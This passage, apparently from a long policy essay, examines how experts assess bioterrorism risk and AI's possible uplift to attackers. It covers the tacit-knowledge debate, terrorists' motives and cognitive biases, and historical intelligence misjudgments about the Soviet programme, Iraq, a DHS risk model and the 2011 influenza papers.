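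How much those scores matter depends on which part of the work is hardest. According to Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*, AI changes a great deal if the hardest part is finding information, but less, for now, if it is physical procedure that relies on feel and years of practice. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center says that AI tools can help users replace know-how that once took decades to acquire. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs counters that such claims define tacit knowledge too narrowly. It notes that a written procedure always needs adapting to where it is used, because equipment, supplies and local expertise differ.

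Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar argument in her interview. She says a tool is only as threatening as the people who use it, and she doubts that any machine could fully absorb tacit knowledge. Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that an automated laboratory in Shanghai reduces the skill its users need but still depends on people to build, supply and repair it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main complaint is that commentators treat each new technology as if it took the danger from zero to a hundred, when its true contribution might be nothing, half a per cent or ten per cent, which she says would be a lot.

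### The reply that inexperience is a weak defence

In October 2026 scientists at the non-profit SecureBio published a direct reply, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues, 2026), drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They accept that expert judgment takes years to develop and is a real obstacle for novices. But they object that people use "tacit knowledge" both for simple manual skills that improve quickly with practice and for the ability to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented, and that treating these as one barrier makes it look higher than it is. They want evaluators to ask which skills a harmful outcome would really require and how hard those are to learn, since some expertise may be difficult to acquire but unnecessary.

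As evidence that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, an international engineering biology competition, each year. But most of these students have teachers, equipment, teammates and an institution that supports them, which are the conditions Vogel says assessments ignore. The numbers are weaker evidence that someone could learn alone and in secret.

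Vogel's examples come from the frontier of research, and experts' failure to repeat a frontier experiment does not show that beginners cannot learn a routine one. The SecureBio scientists' long experience helps them tell hard skills from easy ones, which a sociologist observing the work might not be able to do. If Gooding was right, however, people with that much experience also forget how much they know.

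Trials with real novices should be better evidence than either side's testimony, but they can be misread too. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that the models in the Active Site trial often gave incorrect advice. Missing know-how was therefore not the only thing that held the novices back.

Like Brent and McKelvey, Jia and colleagues fear that people who work on biosecurity will rely too much on attackers' inexperience. That fear is reasonable even if inexperience is a high barrier today, because no government controls that barrier or can be sure of noticing when it falls. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not recommend relying on it either. She wants inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, partly because they could disrupt a programme while its staff are still learning. She disagrees with SecureBio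 mainly about how hard the work is, and much less about whether governments should act.

### Whether the sociologists project as well

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book compares five programmes: those of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995. In her reply to the reviewers, she concedes that Aum Shinrikyo "operated more like a state than most terrorist groups".

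One of those reviewers, Philip Egert, admires the book but thinks that its framework, when applied to terrorists, "suffers from presuming others would act as we would". He is accusing her of mirror-imaging, which is similar to her own criticism of technical experts. He argues that a terrorist group will weigh a slow and doubtful weapon against a quick conventional attack differently from a modern state, and that it may not even have a steady supply of electricity. She replied that power cuts were common in the Soviet Union too, but agreed that groups at war or on the run may face obstacles that her cases did not include.

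Her standard of success also comes from states. Jacques Hymans, another of the reviewers brought together by Eden and colleagues, complains that the book never makes clear when a programme has succeeded. She answers that a weapon must be capable of causing mass casualties when delivered, which excludes crude local attacks. South Africa's programme failed by that standard, but its leaders had not set that goal. Hymans points out that its main task was to supply weapons for assassination, and that death squads used them extensively.

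He raises a similar doubt about the Soviet Union, whose scientists struggled for years to meet military requirements. He thinks the accidental release of anthrax from one of their facilities in 1979 could have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the town. She correctly replies that an accident is not a weapon, but an evaluator worried about deaths will care about both.

Hymans and Montgomery also wonder how a programme as badly run as the Soviet one achieved anything. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley credits a few facility directors and political figures who worked around the system. That may well be true, but five cases are too few to test a theory that attributes failures to poor organisation and successes to exceptional people.

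None of the five was a lone individual, yet Hymans calls the idea of one terrorist making a weapon of mass destruction in a basement "a complete Hollywood fantasy". He reasons that if superpowers found it so hard, an amateur has no chance. This works only if the amateur is attempting the same thing. Someone with narrower aims does not have to satisfy a general, and someone working alone has no rival departments to contend with. But a lone amateur also has no colleagues, no teacher and no salary to live on through years of failure, so the task could just as easily be harder for them than it was for the state programmes.

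In her interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is more cautious than Hymans. She would assess people by what they already know. A group with no training might never succeed, a career biologist would have less to learn, and a former weapons scientist might recover old skills. She also says she cannot rule out somebody using AI to produce a biological weapon one day.

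## The view that assessment should start from what attackers want

The arguments about AI models and about tacit knowledge both begin with someone who is already trying to make a biological weapon. Researchers who study terrorism begin earlier, with the choice of weapon. Nearly everyone who kills for a cause uses non-biological weapons, and these researchers think an assessment should explain why before it considers laboratory skill. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, they want to know how many people seek mass harm and what share of them would choose a biological weapon.

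### Why most violent groups choose something else

Terrorist groups tend to be cautious about new weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian attribute this to the consequences of failure. A weapon that does not work wastes scarce money, embarrasses the group and may expose its members to the police. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and a group that already has them gains little from a long experiment that may fail.

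Most groups also have supporters to consider. Even the Islamic State would not want a weapon that harmed large numbers of its own people, and nobody can be sure where an epidemic will spread. A group that wants to destroy a whole population has more reason to be interested in biological weapons than one that wants recruits or concessions. The second kind of group can pursue its aims with a bomb, and would probably lose sympathy by spreading disease.

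Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin make a related case in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (2026), published in CTC Sentinel by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. They start from what a technology offers a terrorist, which may differ from what its designers intended or what an engineer finds impressive. Two existing checklists of attractive features include reliability, low cost and simplicity, and one also includes whether the method is enjoyable, which a biologist testing an AI model would be unlikely to consider. The three scholars acknowledge that there is little evidence for either checklist, but they think history supports the general point. Terrorists have quickly adopted new ways of communicating, from newspapers to social media, but for attacks they have mostly used whatever was cheap and readily available.

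Ideology can make the same event attractive to one group and repellent to another. In CTC Sentinel (2022), Gary Ackerman, Zachary Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek considered whether COVID-19 had made biological weapons more appealing. They thought it might encourage apocalyptic cults and some radical environmentalists, far-right groups and Islamist extremists, but was more likely to discourage most other terrorists. An assessor who looked only at what the pandemic had taught people about disease would have missed that difference. The three researchers were judging how groups would probably react, and drew where they could on a record of 107 incidents that they call "relatively meager".

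### Three schools and the same few cases

Specialists who agree that motive matters can still disagree about the size of the danger. In 2011 Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, divided experts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) terrorism into optimists, pessimists and pragmatists. He observed that all three groups rely on the same limited set of cases but reach very different conclusions.

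The optimists think a mass-casualty attack is very unlikely and worry about the cost of preparing for it. The political scientist John Mueller, an optimist, argues in *Simplicity and Spook* (2005) that overreaction can create the damage that terrorists want but cannot cause on their own. The pessimists think that the means of carrying out such an attack are spreading and that somebody will use them. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Koblentz classes as a pessimist, distinguishes in NDU Press' *A Policymakers Guide* between threats, which are particular groups, and risks, which are lasting vulnerabilities to technology. Governments can destroy al-Qaeda, but the vulnerability would remain. Pragmatists such as Jessica Stern and Jonathan Tucker take a middle position. They think the danger is real but depends on which groups have both the wish and the ability to attack.

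The case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo can support opposite lessons. The terrorism analyst Peter Bergen, in CTC Sentinel (2026), takes it as a reason for scepticism, because a rich group with trained scientists still failed to build a true weapon of mass destruction. Byman and Subrahmanian cite the same cult as the kind of actor to fear. Both readings are fair, since the cult's failure is evidence about ability and its attempt about motive.

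Koblentz calls the schools ideal types, and the same expert may argue like an optimist one year and a pragmatist the next. Lasting conversions seem to be less common, but he names two notable ones. Stern, who had been a pessimist, and Bruce Hoffman, who had been an optimist, both became pragmatists.

### Shortcuts that lower the estimate and shortcuts that raise it

Koblentz attributes part of the disagreement to heuristics, the mental shortcuts people use to judge how likely something is, and to the biases that result. Researchers usually study these in the general public, but he finds them among experts too.

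Availability is the habit of judging likelihood by how easily examples come to mind. In an example from Yudkowsky (2008), most people wrongly think that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter, because words that begin with R are easier to recall. Availability lowers the estimate when an event has no precedent. According to RAND's *Can We Predict Where Terrorists Will Strike Next?* (2017), people might have dismissed the plan for the 11 September 2001 attacks as far-fetched if the police had arrested the hijackers a week earlier.

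A closely related mistake is, in the economist Thomas Schelling's phrase, "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". Before the anthrax letters of 2001, hardly anyone had studied an attack of that kind, and Koblentz lists only two exceptions. Hindsight bias, which he also discusses, can encourage complacency, because once a surprise such as Pearl Harbor has happened, the warnings look obvious and people expect to recognise the next ones in time.

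Other shortcuts push the estimate up:

- Availability does so when a danger gets a great deal of publicity. Koblentz points out that in 2007 AIDS killed 2 million people, avian influenza killed 59 and biological terrorism killed nobody.
- The conjunction fallacy makes a detailed story seem more probable than a vague one, although each added detail is one more thing that has to happen. A plot with five steps, each with an even chance of success, works about 3 per cent of the time. President Bill Clinton became alarmed about biological attack after reading a thriller, *The Cobra Event*.
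- Representativeness is judging by resemblance to a type. An analyst who expects the next terrorist group to behave like Aum Shinrikyo, because Aum fits the popular image of a bioterrorist, forgets how few groups have resembled it.
- The affect heuristic turns strong feeling into a high estimate. Disease frightens people more than many likelier dangers do, and after the 2001 attacks Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit, as Bergen recounts.

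Koblentz's third category covers biases, such as overconfidence, that damage the debate whichever direction they skew estimates. His list is useful for checking one's own reasoning, but it cannot settle which school is right, because an expert can reach a correct estimate through biased reasoning and each school can find biases in the others. An evaluator who avoided all these biases could still be mirror-imaging, since it is possible to handle probabilities carefully without knowing what a particular attacker wants.

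### Leitenberg's charge of exaggeration

Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland and one of Koblentz's optimists, has argued for years that American officials exaggerated the danger. His main complaint, in *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism*, is that they mistook vulnerability for threat. A vulnerability assessment estimates how much harm an attack would do, while a threat assessment needs evidence that somebody is trying to carry one out. In 2008 an assistant secretary of the Department of Homeland Security illustrated "the current biological threat environment" by describing an attack on a city the size of Providence, Rhode Island. Modellers had made up the scenario, and Leitenberg objected that it referred to no "validated threat". He made the same criticism of the department's official risk assessment, which relied partly on experts' subjective probabilities.

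He also blames the word "bioterrorism". According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary of his argument (2006), once officials applied the word to any use of a biological weapon, even by a state, it became easy to credit terrorists with the capabilities of states. This is an unusual kind of skill projection, because evaluators project the abilities of a large government programme rather than their own.

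Even the estimates for states were doubtful. American officials counted four countries with offensive biological weapons programmes in 1972, ten in 1989 and thirteen in 2001, then removed about a third of them from the list. Leitenberg thinks the true number may have stayed at four or five up to 1989. He found no evidence that any state had helped terrorists obtain such weapons. The US government nevertheless appropriated $64 billion for biodefence between the anthrax letters and 2009.

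In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* (2009) he adds, much as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does, that constant public warnings can attract terrorists to the weapons.

The alarm may have influenced speeches more than decisions, at least in the early years. Stover (2011), in *CBRN Terrorism Obsession Prior to 9/11*, expected to find that scholars, policymakers and intelligence agencies had been obsessed with such weapons before the 2001 attacks. Stover concluded that the rhetoric came close to obsession but research topics, policies and intelligence priorities did not. That finding does not cover the heavy spending after the attacks.

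Leitenberg's distinction between vulnerability and threat is sound, and useful for reading an AI company's test results. His standard of proof is harder to accept, because a careful attacker tries not to become a validated threat. The government had validated no such threat before the anthrax letters arrived. The FBI later held a government scientist, Bruce Ivins, solely responsible. Leitenberg calls the case an outlier because a trained insider had access that terrorist groups lacked. He is right about the groups, but the letters still killed people, and he concedes that the FBI's finding changed the whole picture of where the main risk lay.

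### Motives that change and attackers without followers

Al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda became interested in biological weapons because it heard they were easy to make. If so, its motives depended partly on its beliefs about technology, and Leitenberg's own argument supports an objection to starting from motive alone. Forest (2012) argues more generally in *Framework for Analyzing the Future Threat of WMD Terrorism* that changes in practical and strategic constraints can increase a group's willingness to pursue such weapons as well as its ability. A group that rejected biological weapons as slow and unreliable in 2005 might not reject them if AI made the work quicker.

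How much this matters depends on whether past groups avoided biological weapons because they lacked interest or because the work was difficult. Terrorism scholars give both explanations. Byman and Subrahmanian emphasise limited interest. Glazzard and his colleagues, who argue that people overstate AI's importance to terrorists, say technical difficulty largely explains why chemical, biological and radiological attacks are so rare.

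Bergen also describes two decades of exaggerated fear about terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, and attributes the terrorists' failures to high technical barriers. He has changed his emphasis because he now thinks AI and synthetic biology will probably lower those barriers. He also finds the new warnings more believable because they come from AI industry leaders rather than politicians. That reason is weak, because industry leaders know what their models can do but have no special knowledge of what terrorists want, and Bergen's own history is most informative on that subject. His better evidence is that terrorists have begun to use AI tools, which are now cheap and familiar. A researcher who interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram found that they had used AI to plan attacks, though not with weapons of mass destruction, which are still expensive and unfamiliar.

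We also can't learn much about exceptions from a general account of terrorists' preferences, and one exception could be enough for a catastrophe. If, to use invented numbers, 99.9 per cent of 10,000 violent extremists would never consider a biological weapon, ten still might. Byman and Subrahmanian accept that small probabilities of enormous harm justify vigilance. Glazzard and his colleagues reply that money and attention spent on an imagined catastrophe are not available for likelier attacks. They add that fear of terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Their reply is a good argument against unlimited spending, but it does not show that the ten are harmless.

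Terrorism scholars may also assume that other attackers will be as restrained as the groups they know best. In the 1970s Brian Jenkins of RAND observed that terrorists wanted a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead. *Chemical Biological Radiological Nuclear terrorism*, from the Israeli counter-terrorism institute ICT, argues that the 2001 attacks left no doubt that terrorists would deliberately kill thousands. Al-Qaeda still had political aims and a following, but some newer attackers have neither. The FBI now calls people driven mainly by hatred of society and a desire for its collapse "nihilistic violent extremists". Byman and Subrahmanian warn that many of them want mass casualties and have no constituents to restrain them.

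That warning comes from terrorism scholars, so the discipline is aware of the problem. People who lack political restraint don't necessarily have patience or skill, and someone who hates everyone may still prefer a gun to months of work on a biological weapon. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke criticise the habit of picturing extremists as swift and skilled users of every new technology. An evaluator could easily make the same mistake about nihilists.

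### What should change each school's mind

The optimists' case would weaken if investigators found a group with trained people making steady progress towards a biological weapon, which is the validated threat that Leitenberg asked for. A rise in serious attempts as AI tools spread would also weaken it, even if every attempt failed, because it would show that difficulty had been holding people back.

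Pessimists have made some forecasts that can be checked. In 2005 Senator William Frist called a biological attack within ten years "inevitable", and he was wrong. In 2008 a congressional commission judged it "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *The Bioterror Threat*. A miss on that forecast is weaker evidence against the pessimists, because the commission had allowed that there might be no attack.

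Years without a catastrophic attack are much weaker evidence against a pessimist who predicts only a rare disaster. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of such an attack at 15 per cent and another puts it at 1 per cent. The probability of eighteen years without one would be about 5 per cent if the first expert were right and 83 per cent if the second were, so such a period would be strong evidence for the second. But if the estimates were 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, the probabilities would be 83 and 98 per cent, and the same eighteen years would barely help to decide between them, even though the estimates differ tenfold.

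Danzig's version is harder still to test against the record of attacks, because he describes a vulnerability. Better defences would be evidence that the vulnerability had shrunk. A pessimist who also claims that easier technology will produce more attackers should be less confident if capable AI spreads for years without an increase in attempts, provided investigators would have noticed them.

The pragmatists' position can fit almost any outcome unless they say in advance which groups they consider dangerous. Ackerman and his colleagues did this when they named the ideologies that the pandemic might encourage. The case for studying particular actors would be much weaker if serious attempts came mostly from groups they expected the pandemic to discourage, or if motive and ideology predicted such attempts no better than technical training.

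## Whether evaluators' assumptions have distorted bioweapons assessments before

Technical evaluators, sociologists and terrorism scholars have all been accused of projecting their own assumptions onto the attacker. Past assessments offer a way to test this, because archives, defectors and inspectors have sometimes revealed what the adversary was doing. But a wrong estimate does not prove mirror-imaging, since analysts also make mistakes when their information is scarce or outdated, when the adversary deceives them, or when someone benefits from a frightening answer.

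### What the superpowers believed after 1969

President Richard Nixon announced the end of the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969. The United States then destroyed its stockpiles and converted its facilities, and in April 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet leadership had already approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, according to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The expanded programme had 40 to 50 facilities and became illegal in 1975, when the treaty took effect.

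Many people who worked in the Soviet biological weapons program believed that the Americans were cheating too. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) draws on interviews that Zilinskas and Leitenberg held with former weapons scientists. All of them had been required to attend briefings where the KGB told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a team to see former American weapons buildings that were about to become cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. People who doubted the closures could always suppose that the work had moved to universities and private companies, though Soviet intelligence never found it.

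The Soviet government, which was secretly breaking a treaty, assumed that the United States was doing the same. Projection of its own goals may explain part of this belief, but the belief had other sources, including a real American programme in the past. In August 1967, when that programme still existed, a Soviet decree reviewed the evidence that it was extensive and called for matching preparations. The Soviets' mistake was to go on believing in the programme after it had ended.

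The Americans also encouraged the mistake. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they had a double agent report that the offensive programme was continuing in secret. The CIA and the National Security Council found out only in early 1971, and the deception had stopped by the middle of that year (Garthoff (2000), *Polyakov's Run*).

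Historians have not settled how much harm the deception did. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history suggested that the deception helped to convince Soviet leaders, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). They thought that, at the least, Soviet officials had increased production of one weapon because they wrongly believed the United States was doing so. Two years later Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both conclusions could be right, since a false belief might raise the output of one weapon without being the reason for the programme.

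However, the evidence for his conclusion is thin. He relies partly on Central Committee papers that never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992, about fifteen years after the decision. He also relies on interviews with senior scientists and former officials, but Zilinskas warns that even managers in the programme's civilian branch lacked the clearance to know how leaders made such decisions.

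Zilinskas puts more weight on the people who stood to gain. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up. Zilinskas thinks he saw that the quickest way to get it was to stress biology's military uses and the likelihood that the Pentagon was pursuing them. Ovchinnikov is said, perhaps wrongly, to have remarked that the Central Committee would never pay for ten drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Soviet military intelligence also often gave the General Staff vastly exaggerated figures for American strength, which helped generals win funds for the weapons they favoured.

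Zilinskas also thinks that the heads of the Soviet intelligence services must have known that the American programme had really ended. If so, they were not mirror-imaging, and only people further down, who believed what they heard, were mistaken. Mirror-imaging may have made the story easier to believe, but no one can check whether it did more than that while the documents from the time of the decision remain secret.

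Americans could have made the opposite mistake, by assuming that the Soviets would see as little use for these weapons as Nixon did. Some officials do seem to have been too trusting. Christopher Davis, who served on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, recalls in Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis* that people worried considerably about Soviet compliance in the 1980s, especially after the anthrax accident of 1979, and that "a lot of cold water" was poured on these worries. But the CIA judged, in a Soviet-era assessment declassified in 2015, that the Soviet Union had expanded its research over the previous decade to include genetic engineering. Western governments lacked proof, because the two superpowers had removed on-site inspection from the British draft of the treaty and the Soviets guarded this programme even more closely than their nuclear one. They got proof in October 1989, when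 the director of a major Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain.

In the related field of chemical weapons, the Americans overestimated the Soviets' willingness to strike first. Senior officials of the late 1970s, including the defence secretary Harold Brown, expected the Soviet army to use chemical weapons in a major war even if NATO did not. A Soviet general later said that his side regarded them as a secondary, purely retaliatory weapon. Zilinskas attributes the American error to successful Soviet deception. This differs from mirror-imaging and needs a different remedy, because analysts who try to see the world from the Soviet point of view can still be deceived.

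### Iraq

The Soviets had refused to believe that a rival had given up its weapons. Thirty years later, American intelligence made the same mistake about Iraq. In October 2002 the agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The United States invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles. Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons in 1991 and afterwards could not prove it.

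The WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry, reported in 2005 that it had found no sign of the intelligence agencies distorting the evidence on Iraq's weapons. It concluded that analysts had believed what they told the president and were "simply wrong". The CIA's own review, *Misreading Intentions*, dated January 2006, examined the reasons in more detail and came closer than most official documents to admitting mirror-imaging. Its "analyst liabilities" included a failure to look at Iraq's deceptive behaviour "through an Iraqi prism", according to the press release reproduced in *The CIA Iraq 'mea culpa'* (2012).

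Between 1991 and 2003, Saddam Hussein's main aim was to have UN sanctions lifted without endangering his regime. He had to cooperate with inspectors enough to end the sanctions, but he also wanted to limit foreign intrusion and avoid humiliation. According to the National Security Archive (2013), he later told the FBI that he had been deliberately vague about his weapons because of Iran. Analysts would therefore often have seen Iraqi officials acting as if they were hiding weapons when they had none. LobeLog's *Declassified CIA Document says Reasons for Iraqi deception about WMDs were misread* compares this pattern with Iran's later conduct towards nuclear inspectors.

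A calculation with invented numbers separates this error from another one. Suppose an analyst begins by thinking there is a 70 per cent chance that Iraq has the weapons, and that an armed Iraq would obstruct inspectors 90 per cent of the time. The analyst must also judge how often a disarmed Iraq would obstruct them. Someone who imagines how a Western government would behave with nothing to hide might say 10 per cent. When Iraq then obstructs the inspectors, the chance that it is armed becomes

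(0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1)

which is about 95 per cent. An analyst who understands Saddam's fear of Iran might say that a disarmed Iraq would obstruct inspectors 70 per cent of the time, and would end at 75 per cent. Seeing Iraq through Saddam's eyes would have made the analyst a good deal less certain, but it would not have produced the right answer, because most of the error was already in the 70 per cent.

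That starting figure came from Iraq's record of possessing such weapons and lying about them. The CIA review found that analysts spent too little time considering whether Iraq's behaviour had changed. In a passage quoted in PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing* (2012), the reviewers accept that most of what Iraq was saying by the end of 1995 was accurate. The Carnegie Endowment had suggested a similar explanation in 2004, that analysts might have failed to track how Iraq's old stocks had decayed and might have assumed that production would keep growing despite inspections and sanctions. Analysts can extrapolate in this way without any theory of what Saddam wanted.

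The agencies also had little information. The United States had no embassy in Baghdad and few human sources, and Iraqi security was ruthless. The commission's finding about the agencies also does not exonerate the politicians who used their work. A prewar British government memo, also in the National Security Archive's collection, recorded that in Washington "intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy".

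Saddam, in turn, misjudged American intentions, partly because he thought the CIA was much better at spying than it was. Presumably he expected it to know that he had no weapons of mass destruction. According to The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*, he sent offers of better relations through diplomats and journalists, and a former CIA officer thought Saddam saw the crisis as power politics that would end in a deal.

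Iraq is the clearest example of mirror-imaging among these cases, but even there, mirror-imaging probably turned an existing, mistaken suspicion into near certainty. The case also concerns a government's intentions, so it provides no evidence about whether evaluators overrate a lone attacker's skill.

### The experts recruited after Iraq

The WMD Commission told the president that American intelligence agencies knew "disturbingly little" about many adversaries' weapons programmes and even less about their intentions. The reforms that followed addressed the weapons more than the intentions. In November 2006 the National Counterproliferation Center, part of the office that oversees the agencies, set up the Biological Sciences Experts Group to give them better access to biologists. The commission, the National Academy of Sciences and a congressional subcommittee had all recommended more such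 expertise.

The group's members came from universities, companies and non-governmental organisations, and advised as independent consultants. They could help to design experiments, interpret results and review the agencies' scientific work, and their remit included assessments of hostile states and groups. The organisers hired them through a scheme that the intelligence agencies had created to bring in outside experts from several disciplines, typically social scientists. Yet Vogel found no sign that any historian, social scientist or other non-technical expert had joined. As far as anyone outside could tell, the organisers were using the scheme as a convenient way to contract technical experts.

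The choice is odd because the center's director had argued the opposite six months earlier. He told Congress on 4 May 2006 that the key questions concerned what real adversaries intended and could do, and were "primarily not highly technical in nature". He said that focusing on technology alone could lead people to imagine nightmares with no basis in reality. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) quotes the testimony.

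Vogel sees the group as part of a longer pattern. The CIA had gathered its technical weapons specialists into one centre in the early 1990s and a larger one in 2001, and military intelligence had formed its own scientific advisory group in 1998. The journalist Gareth Porter, writing mainly about Iran, argues that the first CIA centre had a built-in tendency to assume that suspected countries were building weapons. Ellen Laipson, a senior intelligence officer for the Middle East at the time, told him that the centre's analysts "believed a lot" in what they could learn from a programme's technical capabilities and saw little need for people who knew the country.

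Vogel's evidence shows which experts the government thought it was missing after Iraq, but it doesn't prove that the biologists gave bad advice. The agencies employ plenty of political analysts elsewhere, and a group set up to answer biological questions would naturally consist of biologists. Vogel also relied on public information and an official's email, so she could have missed members with other backgrounds. To show distortion, she would need an assessment that was wrong because the group's members lacked knowledge outside biology.

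### An attacker treated like the weather

In 2006, the Department of Homeland Security finished a bioterrorism risk assessment that covered 28 biological agents and was meant to guide spending on defence. It used a large computer model built as an event tree, which divides an attack into a series of steps and gives each possible outcome a probability. Experts supplied the probabilities, including those for the choices that terrorists would make.

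In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, published a report severely criticizing the Department of Homeland Security's model of bioterrorism risk. The committee found mathematical errors, needless complexity and a way of presenting results that made them impossible to check. Its most basic objection was that the model treated a terrorist's decision as a random event, like an earthquake. Terrorists watch what the defender does and look for weak points, so the committee held that the probability of each choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". According to an appendix to the report, the department's probabilities for terrorists' choices did not depend on how much damage each choice would do.

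The consequences can be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers choose between two kinds of attack. Experts estimate that the first has a 60 per cent chance of being chosen and would cause 100 units of harm, and that the second has a 40 per cent chance and would cause 80. The government then buys a defence that cuts the harm from the first to 10 units.

| Assumption about the attacker (invented figures) | Expected harm before the defence | Expected harm after it |
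|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random, with fixed odds | 92 | 38 |
| Knows both methods and switches to the more harmful | 100 | 80 |
| Knows only the first method and keeps to it | 100 | 10 |

In a model with fixed odds, the defence saves 54 units. It saves only 20 against an attacker who switches, and 90 against one who cannot. Estimating its value therefore requires evidence about whether the attacker can switch.

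The department's modellers gave terrorists no goals at all. That is a different mistake from mirror-imaging, which would have meant giving them American goals, though an evaluator could make either by paying too little attention to the adversary. The committee's proposed remedy brings back the risk of mirror-imaging. It wanted models of intelligent adversaries who observe American defences and "seek to maximize the achievement of their own objectives". Somebody has to specify those objectives, and an adversary who studies every defence and always maximises may resemble a decision analyst more than the cautious, habit-bound groups that terrorism scholars describe. The committee recognised part of this risk. In the National Research Council's *The Critical Contribution of Risk Analysis to Risk Management*, a chapter of the same review, it told experts who estimate terrorists' values to take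 "special care not to filter these estimates through their own values".

Critics disagreed about what else the model needed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation complained that it gave no idea how much to worry about bioterrorism compared with other kinds of terrorism or with natural disease, which requires an estimate of how often anyone would try. But the Research Council's committee wanted to remove the step that estimated how often terrorists would begin an attack, calling it a "distracting embellishment". The committee was more interested in how an attacker would choose than in how many attackers there were.

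The committee advised the government not to base decisions on the model until the Department of Homeland Security had corrected it. The department replied that it valued the review and would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations", which left it free to decide which ones qualified. Unlike the Iraq estimate, the department's figures have never been checked against an outcome, because no attack followed to compare them with. The objection to them is that the method could not have represented a real opponent, even if some of its rankings were right.

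### The influenza papers

In late 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, were preparing to publish experiments that made a bird flu virus more transmissible. The US government feared that terrorists might use the work. An official panel of outside experts, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, at first recommended that the teams publish their general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments to do harm. The board later reversed that recommendation, and both papers appeared in full.

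Vogel studied how the board had reached its view and summarised her findings in the Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* in February 2014. The board concentrated on the written manuscripts. Its members spoke to the two lead scientists but did not visit the laboratories or hold long interviews with the researchers who had done the experiments over several years. So, she argues, the board could not tell how much of the work depended on tacit knowledge, which it needed to know to judge whether a terrorist group could repeat it.

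Vogel reports that the government involved the main intelligence units responsible for biological threats, whose job was to know about terrorist groups, only after the board had issued its first recommendations. By then, many analysts distrusted the board, which faced accusations of conflicts of interest and of pursuing an agenda. The units had no access to the manuscripts or the board's discussions. Intelligence analysts also had almost no contact with social scientists who could have told them about terrorists' motives or how hard it is to repeat an experiment.

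If board members assumed that a competent reader could turn the text into a working experiment, they were projecting their own skill onto that reader, since the text probably told them a great deal because they were experts. The assumption fits the "biotech revolution" model, and the 2002 virology experiment that others failed to repeat is a reason to doubt it. But the influenza case does not establish that the board was wrong. Nobody has tested whether a hostile group could have used the papers, and the years since publication provide little evidence, because few groups may have wanted to try. The board may also have been thinking of a well-staffed state laboratory, whose scientists would already have had much of the know-how.

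A simpler explanation is that the board's position encouraged it to focus on the manuscripts, which it had in hand. It also controlled who else could read them, and intelligence analysts could not correct its estimate without seeing them. Different members might have asked better questions about terrorists, but they would still have had no one to ask. Vogel's remedies reflect this, since she wants a new forum with a neutral mediator as well as a wider range of experts. Her account is one scholar's reconstruction, and board members might describe their reasoning differently.

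### When the adversary is listening

In the cases so far, a poor picture of the adversary misled the people who held it, but such a picture can also reach the adversary. In a captured memo that journalists reported in 2001, Ayman al-Zawahiri told a colleague that their enemies' fears had drawn al-Qaeda to biological weapons. He had less reason to exaggerate in a private memo than in a public statement, but he may have been looking for arguments to support a project he already favoured. A single memo also cannot show how much the enemies' warnings contributed to the weapons effort that al-Qaeda began. The memo is good evidence that a threat imagined by defenders can catch an attacker's interest, but not evidence about whether the defenders had imagined it correctly.

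Similarly, some former Soviet weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that an American scientist's article and book, published soon after the Second World War, were the main reason their government strengthened its programme in the 1950s. This influence was different in kind because the American had worked on a real programme and was not speculating about what an enemy might do. But in both cases, people on one side learned what to take seriously from the other side's public statements.

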